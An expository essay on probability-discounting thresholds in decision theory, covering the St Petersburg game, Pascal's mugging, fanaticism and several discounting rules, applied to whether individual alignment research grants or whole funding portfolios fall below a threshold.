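# Probability-discounting thresholds applied to single grants and to whole research portfolios

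## Why anyone would ignore small probabilities

Probability discounting means treating any probability below some threshold as zero when making a decision, whatever is at stake. The cut-off is called the discounting threshold, or t. The term can mislead, because "discounting" usually means giving something less weight, as economists do with future income, rather than none. Risk analysts use a similar idea, the de minimis principle, to disregard very unlikely hazards. Philosophers came to probability discounting through gambles that offer a tiny chance of an enormous prize. It now matters to funders because some of the projects they could support resemble those gambles.

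Suppose a foundation is considering a $100,000 grant for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose its staff estimate that the project has a one-in-a-billion chance of averting a catastrophe. This is the grant's difference-making probability, meaning the probability that the catastrophe would happen in the baseline, where the foundation does not spend the money, but would not happen if it did. This probability can be tiny even when the catastrophe is fairly likely, because one grant rarely determines whether it happens.

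The foundation can afford a thousand such grants, $100 million in all. If the projects are different enough for their chances to add up, the whole budget has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of averting the catastrophe. Suppose everyone at the foundation ignores probabilities below one in ten million. A programme officer who reads the applications one at a time will turn down all thousand, because each project's chance of success is a hundredth of the threshold. The board agrees with the officer about every project and about the threshold, but may well approve the budget because it considers the grants together, and their combined chance is ten times the threshold.

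### Expected value

Two people who simply maximised expected value could not end up in this position. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a lottery that gives a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. Its expected value is $50 + $40 + $90 = $180, which is roughly what a player would average per ticket over a great many tickets, though no single ticket pays that amount. Philosophers usually replace the dollars with "utility", a measure of how good or preferable an outcome is, which need not increase in proportion to money.

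The same calculation applies to the grant. If the catastrophe would kill the eight billion people now alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it is worth eight lives in expectation, at $12,500 a life. The full budget is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, at the same cost per life. Because a thousand times the money buys a thousand times the expected benefit, it makes no difference whether the grants are evaluated singly or together. It starts to matter only when an evaluator treats every probability below some threshold as zero.

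Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, sets out two standard arguments for maximising expected value. The first is that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of plausible-looking axioms behaves as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. The second is that over a long run of bets, the average result is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected value, so taking the bets with the highest expected value is overwhelmingly likely to be the best policy.

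But the long-run argument depends on which bets come along. Kosonen imagines Satan offering humanity a coin toss every fifty years. Heads brings bliss on distant planets, and tails brings fifty years of excruciating pain for everyone on Earth. The coin is so biased that the chance of at least one heads in twenty million tosses is one in a googolplex (a one followed by 10^100 zeros). If the prize is big enough, accepting has the higher expected value every time. But refusing is almost certain to work out better over the whole run, so in this case the long-run argument counts against maximizing expected value.

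### The St Petersburg game

The oldest case of this kind is a coin game. Nicolaus Bernoulli, a mathematician in Basel, described a version with a die to his colleague Pierre Rémond de Montmort in 1713, and Gabriel Cramer simplified it in 1728. Richard Pulskamp has translated the letters as *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). In Cramer's version someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays 1 coin, on the second 2, on the third 4, and the prize keeps doubling. The expected value is

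½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·4 + 1/16·8 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + ½ + …

which grows without limit. An expected-value maximiser should therefore pay any finite price to play, although three times in four the game pays only one or two coins. As Bernoulli and Cramer both observed, nobody of good sense would pay even 20.

Bernoulli's explanation, in a letter of February 1714, is the original threshold proposal. He wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expectation. He also applied this to ordinary lotteries, holding that when there are one or two very large prizes and a great many tickets, the just price of a ticket is less than the prize money divided by the number of tickets. He did not discuss a buyer who takes every ticket and so is certain to collect all the prizes. For that buyer, on his view, the tickets must be worth more as a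 set than the sum of their separate just prices. The foundation's thousand grants have the same structure as this set of tickets.

In 1728 Bernoulli tried to work out how small a probability must be for people to ignore it. He reasoned that a man who refuses to pay 20 coins to play must regard winning 20 or more as impossible. The prizes of that size are 32, 64, 128 and so on, and their combined probability is 1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + … = 1/32, so this man treats any probability up to 1/32 as zero. That also excludes the 16-coin prize, which has a probability of exactly 1/32, and the four remaining prizes make the game worth 2 coins. (In a 1732 letter to his cousin Daniel, he kept the 16-coin prize and got 2½.) The procedure is slightly odd, because Bernoulli derived the threshold from the combined probability of all the large prizes but applied it to a single prize.

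He also admitted that he could not say where the threshold should be. He wrote that the limits of these small probabilities have "a certain latitude", and he saw no reason to treat a chance of 1/100 as zero but not a chance of 1/99. Cramer preferred bounded utility, still the main rival remedy, which limits how good an outcome can be. If no prize is worth more than 2²⁴ coins (about 16.8 million), the game is worth 13 coins. Critics such as Kosonen find it odd that extra happy lives should matter less the more happy lives there already are.

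The puzzle returns if the prizes are something that doesn't lose value as it accumulates, perhaps days of happy life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that the game has an infinite expectation even though every prize is finite. Bradley Monton defends the strongest modern version of Bernoulli's answer. His *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* argues that people who maximise expected utility will, in some situations, very probably and needlessly end up "poor and on death's door", and that they should therefore discount very small probabilities to zero whatever the utilities involved. Nicholas Smith defends the weaker claim that a rational person may ignore such probabilities but need not.

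### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging raises the same problem as the St Petersburg game, but with one large finite prize instead of infinitely many possible outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name in a 2007 blog post, and Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and an unarmed mugger.

The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back a multiple of its contents the next day. Pascal refuses, because he trusts the mugger less as the promised sum grows. The mugger then claims magical powers and offers extra happy days of life instead. Pascal values the ten livres in his wallet at one happy day, and puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver on any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected gain is 100 happy days against a loss of one. Pascal hands over the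 wallet because he maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on it.

Pascal names his odds before he hears the final offer, and that order matters. Some philosophers reply that his credence in the promise should fall at least as fast as the promise grows, which would keep the expected gain small. If that reply fails, the mugger can always win by raising the offer, since he loses nothing by promising more.

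The mugger's claim to magic makes the story easy to dismiss. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* removes the magic. Its mugger warns a descendant of Pascal about a secret plot to release a plague, and explains that the brewery behind the local ale also makes the only vaccine and is £2 short on its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague one chance in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, which makes one in a quadrillion altogether. But perhaps ten quadrillion people could live on Earth over the next billion years if humanity survives, so buying the mugger a pint saves ten lives in expectation. The descendant objects that there is a 99% chance some later disaster would wipe out humanity anyway, but even then the pint saves a tenth of a life in expectation.

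The mugger then points out that similar stories can be told about everything Pascal does. Driving to one grocery shop rather than another, for example, very slightly changes the chance that he will crash into an envoy who is about to conclude a peace treaty. If Pascal counts stakes that large however improbable they are, they will settle almost every choice he makes, including those that seem unrelated to humanity's survival.

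### Fanaticism, and how a threshold blocks it

Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is fanaticism, the view that any probability of a good outcome, however small, can outweigh a certain modest good if the outcome is good enough. More exactly, for every probability p above zero and every finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a chance p of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value with no upper limit on how good an outcome can be has to accept this, because pV is greater than v whenever V is greater than v/p. If p is one in a billion, V has to be more than a billion times v.

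"Fanaticism" sounds like an insult, and Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call theories with this feature "reckless". But the view has serious defenders. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that the ways of avoiding it are worse. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his argument illustrates the view with a choice between a charity that is sure to do some good and a research project that is probably physically impossible but would be enormously valuable if it worked. A fanatic would fund the research project over the charity. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, also includes harms in his definition, on which, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

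A threshold blocks fanaticism by replacing p with zero whenever p is below t. The product p × V is then zero for every V, so the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. With t at one in ten million, handing over the wallet is worth minus one happy day to Pascal. In the St Petersburg game, the threshold removes every prize after a certain toss, leaving a finite sum. The foundation's officer does the same when she values each grant at zero and counts only its cost.

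Fanaticism is a claim about all probabilities, however small, so backing a long shot is not in itself fanatical. People often back projects that will probably fail, and many vote in elections that their own vote will almost certainly not decide. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry uses voting to show that the argument for working on causes with low odds and high stakes is of the same everyday kind. Someone who funds the one-in-a-billion grant because $12,500 per expected life seems a good price, but who would refuse Bostrom's mugger at one in 10 quadrillion, is not a fanatic and may have a threshold between those two probabilities.

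How closely a case resembles a mugging depends partly on whose lives are counted. If we count only people now alive, a $100,000 grant needs a one-in-a-billion chance to reach $12,500 a life. If we add Balfour's ten quadrillion future people, a grant of the same size with a millionth of that chance, one in a quadrillion, costs $10,000 a life. So an expected-value maximiser who counts the far future will accept much longer odds than one who does not, and is more likely to choose grants whose probability falls below a threshold.

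### Grant, agenda, funder and field

The officer and the board disagreed because they looked at different amounts of work. Four units matter for research funding. A grant is one award. An agenda is one line of research, such as trying to understand what happens inside a neural network, and may include dozens of grants. The funder unit is one organisation's whole budget, and the field is all work on the problem, whoever pays for it.

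Every grant belongs to a funder and to the field, but funders and agendas overlap, since one funder may support several agendas and one agenda may draw on several funders. If the foundation sorted its thousand grants into twenty agendas of fifty, each agenda would have about a one-in-twenty-million chance of averting the catastrophe and would fall below the threshold, although the budget as a whole is above it. A smaller foundation that could afford only fifty grants would be just as far below the threshold, unless it also counted other funders' grants.

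## What a threshold removes: outcomes, states or tails

The programme officer turned down all thousand grants because she compared the threshold t with each project's chance of averting the catastrophe. She could instead have compared it with the probability of the catastrophe itself, which may be far above t. Anyone who applies a threshold therefore has to specify which probabilities it applies to, and that choice can determine whether a small grant is given any value.

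Kosonen compares several versions of the rule, using a donor called Shivani who has $10,000 to give. If Shivani gives it to AI safety, she lowers the probability of an AI-driven catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion, a figure based on a rough estimate of what $1 billion would achieve. Her gift is a tenth the size of the foundation's $100,000 grant and a tenth as likely to make a difference. The threshold is still one in ten million, so the probability that her gift makes a difference is too low by a factor of a thousand.

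Kosonen divides the possibilities into three states, meaning ways the world might be that Shivani cannot control:

| | Doom regardless | Doom unless funded | No doom regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | about 0.001 | 0.0000000001 | about 0.999 |
| Fund the grant | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Do nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

The grant changes the outcome only in the middle column, so the probability of that column is the grant's difference-making probability. The probability of catastrophe is about one in a thousand whether or not Shivani gives. Let d be the difference-making probability, V the value of averting the catastrophe and c the cost of the grant in the same units. For someone who maximises expected value, the grant is worth dV − c.

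### Ignoring outcomes

Naive Discounting is the simplest version. Shivani lists the possible outcomes of an option, strikes out every outcome whose probability is below t, and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add to one. She then calculates the expected value as usual:

EU_pd(X) = Σ p(o)·u(o) ÷ Σ p(o), where both sums run over the outcomes with p(o) ≥ t

Here p(o) is the probability of an outcome, u(o) is its value, and "pd" stands for "probability-discounted". The division scales the probabilities of the remaining outcomes to what they would be if Shivani had learned that none of the outcomes she struck out will happen.

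Suppose her list has two entries, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". Both have probabilities far above t whether or not she gives, so she strikes out nothing and the grant is still worth dV − c. Now suppose she describes the same situation with a finer list. If she gives, it has a separate entry for "a catastrophe that my grant prevented", and if she does nothing, it has one for "a catastrophe that my grant would have prevented". Each has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, so she strikes out both and the grant is worth −c.

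Kosonen calls this the Outcome Individuation Problem, and it applies to much more than grants. Someone could list "extinction from an asteroid impact between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055" as one outcome and the same event an hour later as another. Even dividing by the day removes Shivani's catastrophe, because a probability of one in a thousand, spread evenly over the days of a century, comes to about 1 in 37 million a day, which is below her threshold. If she keeps dividing, every outcome of every option eventually falls below the threshold, including the ones in which nothing goes wrong, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

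Counting two outcomes as different only when the decision-maker prefers one to the other does not solve the problem. It would stop anyone from multiplying outcomes by adding details nobody cares about, but extinction on 16 February is presumably a little better than extinction on 15 February, because people get one more day. The two dates would still count as different outcomes, and Shivani could ignore every dated extinction even if the total risk were very high. Kosonen calls this result absurd. She also considers a perfectly sharp dart that lands on a board where every point has a different value. Lowering the threshold until some outcome survives does not help either, because the probability of hitting any particular point may be zero.

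### The dominance objection

Naive Discounting has another defect, even if everyone agrees on the list of outcomes. It conflicts with Statewise Dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some possible state. By this principle, a free ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of $1,000,000 is better than no ticket. But someone who applies Naive Discounting with Shivani's threshold ignores the prize and is indifferent between the two.

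Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, make the same objection in risk analysis. (They also press a dilemma about whether to test risks separately or together.) They give two options and three states, with higher numbers for better outcomes:

| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If the probability of s3 is below the threshold, a person who ignores s3 will consider A and B equally good, even though A is never worse than B and might turn out better. To show that such cases can arise in practice, Lundgren and Stefánsson describe an analyst who has to rank paints for a playground solely by their health risks. One paint contains a chemical that causes cancer in children with a very rare condition, and the paints are otherwise alike. An analyst who ignores s3, the possibility that a child with the condition comes to the playground,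 will rank the paints equally.

The usual reply is to let small probabilities break ties. Under what Kosonen calls Lexical Discounting, people first compare options with the small probabilities removed, then compare any that tie by ordinary expected value. The analyst then picks the harmless paint. Monton makes a similar proposal, adding dominance to the theory as a separate principle.

But a tie-breaker applies only when the options are tied. If the harmful paint is a penny a tin cheaper and the committee cares about price, the paints are no longer equal after discounting, and the committee buys the harmful one. Lundgren and Stefánsson object that ignoring small risks leads people to pass up safety measures that are free or nearly free. The tie-breaker resolves this objection only for the free measures. It doesn't help Shivani, because a grant always costs something. If she ignores her chance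 of making a difference, giving is worse than doing nothing by c, so the two options aren't tied.

Lexical Discounting can also violate dominance. Kosonen takes a threshold of 3%, unrealistically high to keep the numbers simple, and two gambles over four states with probabilities of 49%, 1%, 1% and 49%. Gamble A pays $10, $10, $100 and $0 in these states, and Gamble B pays $10, $100, $100 and $0. B is better because it pays $90 more in the second state and the same in the others. But each gamble has less than a 3% chance of paying $100, so the rule removes that outcome. This leaves A with a 50% chance of $10 out of a remaining 99%, worth about $5.05, and B with a 49% chance of $10 out of 98%, worth $5. The rule therefore ranks A above B, because raising the prize in the second state from $10 to $100 moved that state into the part the rule removes.

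One could discard every dominated option first and apply a threshold only to the rest. Kosonen finds this ad hoc, though she accepts that some people may think the better fit with intuition justifies it.

### Ignoring states

State Discounting avoids that result by removing states instead of outcomes. When Shivani compares two options, she strikes out the same states for both:

EU_pd(X) = Σ p(s)·u(X,s) ÷ Σ p(s), where both sums run over the states with p(s) ≥ t

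Here u(X,s) is the value of option X in state s. In the gambles above, the threshold removes the two 1% states, A and B tie on the remaining states, and the tie-breaker favours B.

For the grant, Shivani strikes out the middle column of the three-state table. In the other two columns, giving and doing nothing lead to the same result apart from the cost, so the grant is worth −c. Kosonen supposes that $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, would save two lives for certain. Shivani should then buy bed nets, however many people a catastrophe would kill. The officer reasoned this way, and of the versions so far, this one best fits the thought that a single small grant will make no difference.

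It depends, however, on using exactly those three columns. An AI catastrophe could happen in many ways, and Shivani could give each its own column. Divided finely enough, every state has a negligible probability, just as every outcome did. Kosonen thinks the only non-arbitrary alternative to dividing states as finely as possible is to divide them by the value of what happens in them. But catastrophes differ in how bad they are, so this would still produce a great many columns in which funding makes the difference. If a huge programme had a 10% chance of averting a catastrophe, spread evenly over two million catastrophes that differ slightly in value, each column would have a probability of 1 in 20 million. Its funders would have to ignore every one of these columns, and therefore the whole 10% chance of success.

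People who use State Discounting must also decide which options to compare when they divide the states. If they compare two at a time, their preferences can go round in a circle. In Kosonen's example, a machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is 2%:

- Option A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2, and nothing otherwise.
- Option B always pays $10.
- Option C pays $1,000 on 1, and $1 otherwise.

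Between A and B, the 2% chance of $1,000 just reaches the threshold, so A is worth $20 and beats B. Between B and C, the $1,000 prize has only a 1% chance, so the threshold removes it and B wins by $10 to $1. Between A and C, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, because the two options pay the same amount on 1 but different amounts on 2. Each state has a 1% chance, so the threshold removes both, leaving C with $1 and A with nothing. The rankings therefore form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

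Comparing all three options at once removes the cycle and makes B the best. But then A beats B when only those two are available and loses to B when C is added. A funder who worked this way might reverse its ranking of two applications because a third had arrived, even if it did not intend to fund the third.

Baseline State Discounting, the version Kosonen applies to Shivani, compares each option separately with doing nothing. That removes both the circle and the dependence on other options, but the violation of dominance returns. She illustrates it with two space programmes. Without either of them, humanity will survive on Earth for one billion years. With them, its lifespan in billions of years depends on which of four events occurs:

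| | E1 (3%) | E2 (1%) | E3 (1%) | E4 (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Programme 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Both programmes have the same small cost, which can be left out here. Programme 1 is better if E2 happens and otherwise no different. Let the threshold be just above 2%, and divide the states by the value of what happens in them. Compared with doing nothing, Programme 1 has a 2% chance of five billion years, from E2 and E3 together. That is below the threshold, so the planner strikes out both events:

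Programme 1: (0.03 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.03

With Programme 2, event E2 leads to two billion years and belongs with E1, in a state with a probability of 4%. Only E3 drops out:

Programme 2: (0.04 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.04

So the planner picks Programme 2, which cannot turn out better than Programme 1 and might turn out three billion years worse. As with the $100 prize, this happens because the planner ignores E2 when evaluating the programme that does well in it but counts E2 when evaluating the other. The tie-breaker has no effect, because 1.03 and 1.04 are not tied.

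### Ignoring tails

The versions so far all go wrong when someone redraws the line between one possibility and the next. Tail Discounting does not depend on where those lines fall. Shivani arranges the possible outcomes of an option from worst to best, then removes a slice of probability t from each end. If the edge of a slice falls within an outcome, she removes only part of that outcome's probability. With p′(o) for what is left of each probability,

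EU_pd(X) = Σ p′(o)·u(o) ÷ (1 − 2t)

Ties again go to the option with the higher ordinary expected value. Dividing an outcome into finer ones does not change the order from worst to best, so the contents of the slices stay the same. The rule also ranks the space programmes correctly. If t is exactly 2%, the top slice of Programme 1 contains all of its chance of five billion years. The top slice of Programme 2 contains its 1% chance of five billion years and another 1% from the outcome below. Both programmes are left with 0.99 ÷ 0.96, or about 1.03, and the tie-breaker favours Programme 1.

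Under Tail Discounting, a person ignores an outcome only if it is extremely good or extremely bad compared with everything else that might happen. Kosonen argues that near-term extinction is probably neither. The future could be worse than extinction if the suffering of people and animals outweighs everything good in it, and it could be much better if technology improves lives. Neither possibility seems very unlikely, so extinction probably lies in the middle of the range, and Shivani has to count it even if its probability is below t.

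The arithmetic for the grant is short. Count extinction as zero and a good future as V, and suppose there is a 1% chance of something worse than extinction. The slice at the bottom comes out of that 1%, and the slice at the top comes out of the good futures. If Shivani gives, a probability of d moves from extinction to a good future, and neither slice touches it. The value of the grant is

dV ÷ (1 − 2t) − c

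If t is one in ten million, this differs from dV − c by two ten-millionths of dV, so Tail Discounting leaves the one-in-10-billion grant with almost all of its expected value.

Shivani compares the threshold t with the probability of a future at least as bad as extinction and with the probability of one at least as good, but never with d. If both probabilities are above t, she counts a contribution of any size, down to a single dollar. If the chance of extinction or anything worse were below t, she would ignore the whole risk, even with a budget a thousand times larger. This version of discounting therefore gives the officer and the board no reason to disagree.

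Tail Discounting can still reduce V, because the best futures lie in the top slice if they are improbable enough. These may include settling other planets and creating digital minds. Kosonen calculates how much is left for Shivani without either, assuming a constant population of 11 billion, lives of 80 years and a further 87,000 years for humanity. That makes about 12 trillion future people, and a 1-in-10-billion chance of saving them is worth about 1,200 lives. The same $10,000 saves about 2.5 lives through bed nets. The 87,000-year estimate may well be too high, since it counts only natural extinction risks, not those people create, but it could be hundreds of times too high without changing which option saves more lives in expectation.

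Because Tail Discounting tolerates small contributions, it does not always rule out paying Pascal's mugger. Someone may already give a non-negligible chance to a future as good as the one the mugger offers, perhaps because they think they may go to heaven. They then cannot remove the mugger's prize as an extreme, and may have to hand over their wallet. A defender of thresholds might reasonably conclude that Tail Discounting does not do what they wanted a threshold to do, since a tiny chance of making an enormous difference can still influence a decision as much as before.

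### Ignoring the tails of the difference

Kosonen mentions a variant that would meet this complaint. Baseline Tail Discounting applies the same procedure to the differences an option makes. For each state, Shivani subtracts what would happen in the baseline, where she does nothing, from what would happen if she gave:

Δ(s) = u(give, s) − u(baseline, s)

She orders these differences from the greatest loss to the greatest gain, removes a probability of t from each end, and averages the rest. The grant makes a difference of −c in the two outer columns of the three-state table and V − c in the middle one. The middle column is now the greatest gain, and its probability of 1 in 10 billion is removed entirely because t is a thousand times larger. The remaining average is −c, so the grant is worthless again, even though its effects and the threshold haven't changed.

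For someone who wants to dismiss small grants, this is a better rule than State Discounting. It does not matter how many kinds of catastrophe there are, because all the large gains sit together at the top of the range. The programme with a 10% chance of success spread over two million catastrophes would lose one ten-millionth from that chance and keep the rest. The rule also behaves more gently at the threshold. When d is greater than t, the value of a grant is

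(d − t)V ÷ (1 − 2t) − c

The foundation's whole budget, with its one-in-a-million chance, keeps about nine-tenths of its expected benefit. Under State Discounting with the three-column table, the benefit jumps from zero to its full value when d reaches t, while under Baseline Tail Discounting it rises gradually from zero.

The result does depend on the baseline, so two people with the same threshold and the same values can rank the same two packages in opposite orders. Kosonen considers one package that pays $1 with a probability of 98% and nothing otherwise, and another that pays $1 with a probability of 99% and loses $1,000,000 otherwise. With t at 1%, someone who starts with nothing removes the million-dollar loss and prefers the riskier package. Someone who already holds the riskier package, and takes it as the baseline, sees the safer one as a 1% chance of avoiding the loss, a 1% chance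 of missing out on $1, and no change otherwise. Both chances fall in the slices they remove, so the packages tie and the tie-breaker favours the safer one.

The preference for the riskier package is strange in itself, since it would persist however large the possible loss became. Ordinary Tail Discounting also leads to this preference, and exposes people to money pumps, which are sequences of trades that are certain to leave them worse off. Both tail versions therefore have problems, though they handle differences in how finely someone describes the possibilities better than Naive or State Discounting does.

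### Abnormality in place of probability

A more radical response is to stop using probability to decide what to ignore. Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* uses abnormality instead. (This is not the Nicholas Smith who holds that discounting is optional.) In his sense, a state is abnormal to the extent that it would call for a special explanation given the evidence. A 20-minute bus ride that takes an hour needs an explanation, such as a breakdown or roadworks. A poker player whose three of a kind loses to a better hand is unlucky, but nothing needs explaining. Smith calls risk measured by abnormality "normic".

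His decision-maker ranks states by abnormality, sets aside those above some level, and weights the rest by their probabilities:

NDEU(A) = Σ Pr(S | ψ)·u(A,S)

Here A is an action, S is a state, and ψ is the proposition that none of the ignored states will occur. Probability still determines how much a state counts, but no longer whether it counts. Smith permits people to ignore abnormal states but does not require it, so they may maximise ordinary expected value instead.

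One attraction of the theory is its treatment of combined risks. Suppose there is a 1 in 20,000 chance that a house contains one type of asbestos and the same chance that it contains another, and the threshold is 1 in 15,000. With a probability threshold, the owner may ignore each type separately but not the overall risk of asbestos, which is 1 in 10,000. Under the theory, finding one type or the other is exactly as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two, so the owner cannot make the risk negligible by dividing it in two.

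Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, reply that the dominance objection still applies. If the condition that makes the paint dangerous is sufficiently abnormal, the analyst may again rank the two paints as equals. Smith offers two answers. One is to accept the result, on the grounds that if it is legitimate to ignore a state, it is legitimate to treat options that differ only in that state as equivalent. The other is to break ties by ordinary expected value. Nobody who followed his theory with this tie-breaker would choose a dominated option, because they would ignore the same states for every action, unlike the planner comparing space programmes. The tie-breaker does not help the committee that can save a penny by choosing the harmful paint, because the saving means the two paints are not tied.

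Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that people should not ignore an abnormal danger when it is cheap to deal with or very severe. Diabetes, Addison's disease and hypothyroidism are all abnormal conditions with affordable treatments. Very high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials give off, are both more abnormal and more dangerous than ordinary levels, so the worst possibilities would be the first that people could ignore.

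Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. If a patient has symptoms of a disease but doesn't have the disease, something else must explain them, so the disease is no longer an abnormal possibility for her. A high radon reading in one building doesn't need special explanation just because levels are low on average, but it would if inspectors had already tested the materials and found nothing. This seems right about the examples. But Smith accepts that, in general, his theory can let people ignore very severe possibilities. He thinks it should, because otherwise the remote chance of crashing into a peace envoy could determine where someone buys groceries.

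Neither side applies the theory to research grants, but its rule for combined risks extends to them. If research projects are like lottery tickets, so that success would be lucky without needing special explanation, a funder may not ignore even the smallest chance of success. If each project's success would be abnormal enough to ignore, the funder may also ignore the chance that at least one succeeds, however many projects there are. A thousand independent projects with a one-in-a-thousand chance each have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. In the second case, Smith's theory would permit the board to fund them, since the board may always maximise ordinary expected value, but it would also permit the board to treat that 63% as zero.

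## Proposed thresholds and the odds of alignment spending

Martin Smith's theory needs no numerical threshold, but the other rules do. So far the foundation has used one in ten million because it keeps the arithmetic easy. The main thresholds that philosophers and mathematicians have proposed run from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The foundation's one-in-a-billion grant is 100,000 times too unlikely to count under the highest of these thresholds, but it exceeds the lowest by a factor of about two million.

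### The thresholds and the reasons for them

The Comte de Buffon, an eighteenth-century French naturalist, set the threshold at 1 in 10,000. This was his estimate of the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which he thought reasonable people ignored. The Marquis de Condorcet, a younger French mathematician, set it at 1 in 144,768. This was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old's, and he reasoned that nobody would worry about it.

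Both men inferred a threshold from what people don't worry about, which is weaker evidence than it looks. A man of 56 can do very little about the risk of dying before tomorrow, so he may ignore it simply because worrying wouldn't help. Someone who maximised expected value would do the same. He might well take a penny pill that removed the risk, which would show that he doesn't treat 1 in 10,000 as zero. The period also matters, because a daily risk of 1 in 10,000 comes to about 3.6% over a year, enough to make many people buy life insurance.

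Monton's threshold is far lower, at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which lies between 1/2⁵⁰ and 1/2⁵¹. He treats the chance that a fair coin lands tails at least fifty times in a row as zero. He considers the threshold subjective within reason. A threshold of 1/2 would be irrational and an astronomically small one unreasonable, but people can rationally use different values in between. Kosonen also finds it implausible that rationality requires one particular threshold. If they are right, two funders can agree about an application's chances and value and still reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake. A foundation whose trustees have different thresholds would then have to decide whose to use.

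*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, a survey of possible cut-offs, includes two more that yield usable numbers. The philosopher Christian Tarsney starts from our uncertainty about how much value the world will contain whatever we do. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of total value, and more likely to reach some. Tarsney argues that, given this uncertainty, a long shot can have a higher expected value than a safer option without stochastically dominating it, and that a rational person may then decline the long shot. The cut-off depends on how wide the uncertainty is compared with the value of the safer option, and he has suggested about one in a billion for practical purposes. His argument permits people to ignore smaller chances but does not require them to. It also concerns the total value in the world, so it does not support a cut-off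 for someone who cares only about the difference her own grant makes.

Kaj Sotala proposes ignoring any event that you would expect to happen less than once in your lifetime, given how often you face the chance of it. Someone who faces a certain kind of risk once a day for sixty years would ignore it if the daily chance were below about 1 in 22,000, which is not far from Buffon's figure. An objection in the same survey is that this makes sense only for payoffs that benefit the person taking the bet. Alignment grants are supposed to benefit people who will outlive the donor, so it is hard to see why the donor's lifespan should set the threshold.

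### Which probability to compare

The value of alignment research depends on the chance that it prevents an AI catastrophe, which can be tiny even if a catastrophe is fairly likely. Supporters often answer the charge that they are chasing tiny probabilities by pointing out that the probability of a catastrophe is not tiny. That may be true, but it is a different probability. If a river has an even chance of flooding a town tonight, the flood deserves attention, but the value of one more sandbag depends on the chance that the levee fails without it and holds with it. A measure that does nothing to hold back the water is worthless even when the chance of a flood is 50%.

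The risk of an AI catastrophe can be above a discounting threshold while a grant's difference-making probability is below it. Experts tend to put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or more. Even a risk of 0.1% would be ten times Buffon's threshold, so nobody who used his threshold or a lower one could ignore the catastrophe itself. The grant's difference-making probability may be a million times smaller. State Discounting with the three-column table and Baseline Tail Discounting both compare this smaller probability with the threshold.

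For a research grant, it helps to break the difference-making probability into three factors:

d = s × a × k

Here s is the chance that the project finds a technique that works and that nobody else would have found in time, a is the chance that the relevant AI developers adopt it if so, and k is the chance that adopting it is decisive, meaning that the catastrophe would happen without the technique and does not happen with it. If s is 1 in 50, a is 1 in 20 and k is one in a million, d comes to the foundation's one in a billion. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

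The size of the risk affects k, because a technique can only avert a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. But a higher risk does not always mean a higher k. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, whatever researchers discover, should put nearly all the probability in the "doom regardless" column of Shivani's table and very little in the middle one. A person can therefore be very worried about AI and still think that a particular grant has almost no chance of helping.

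Multiplying guesses also multiplies their errors. If each of the three factors could be ten times too high or ten times too low, the true chance might be anywhere from one in a trillion to one in a million. The foundation's threshold of one in ten million lies inside that range, so the estimate is not precise enough for the officer to apply a rule that depends on whether d exceeds t.

A grant could also do harm by speeding up the development of dangerous systems or steering a young field in the wrong direction. An expected-value maximiser therefore subtracts the chance of causing a catastrophe, d⁻, from the chance of averting one, d⁺. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill think it would be overly pessimistic to insist that alignment research is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. If they are right, the difference is positive, but we still know little about its size.

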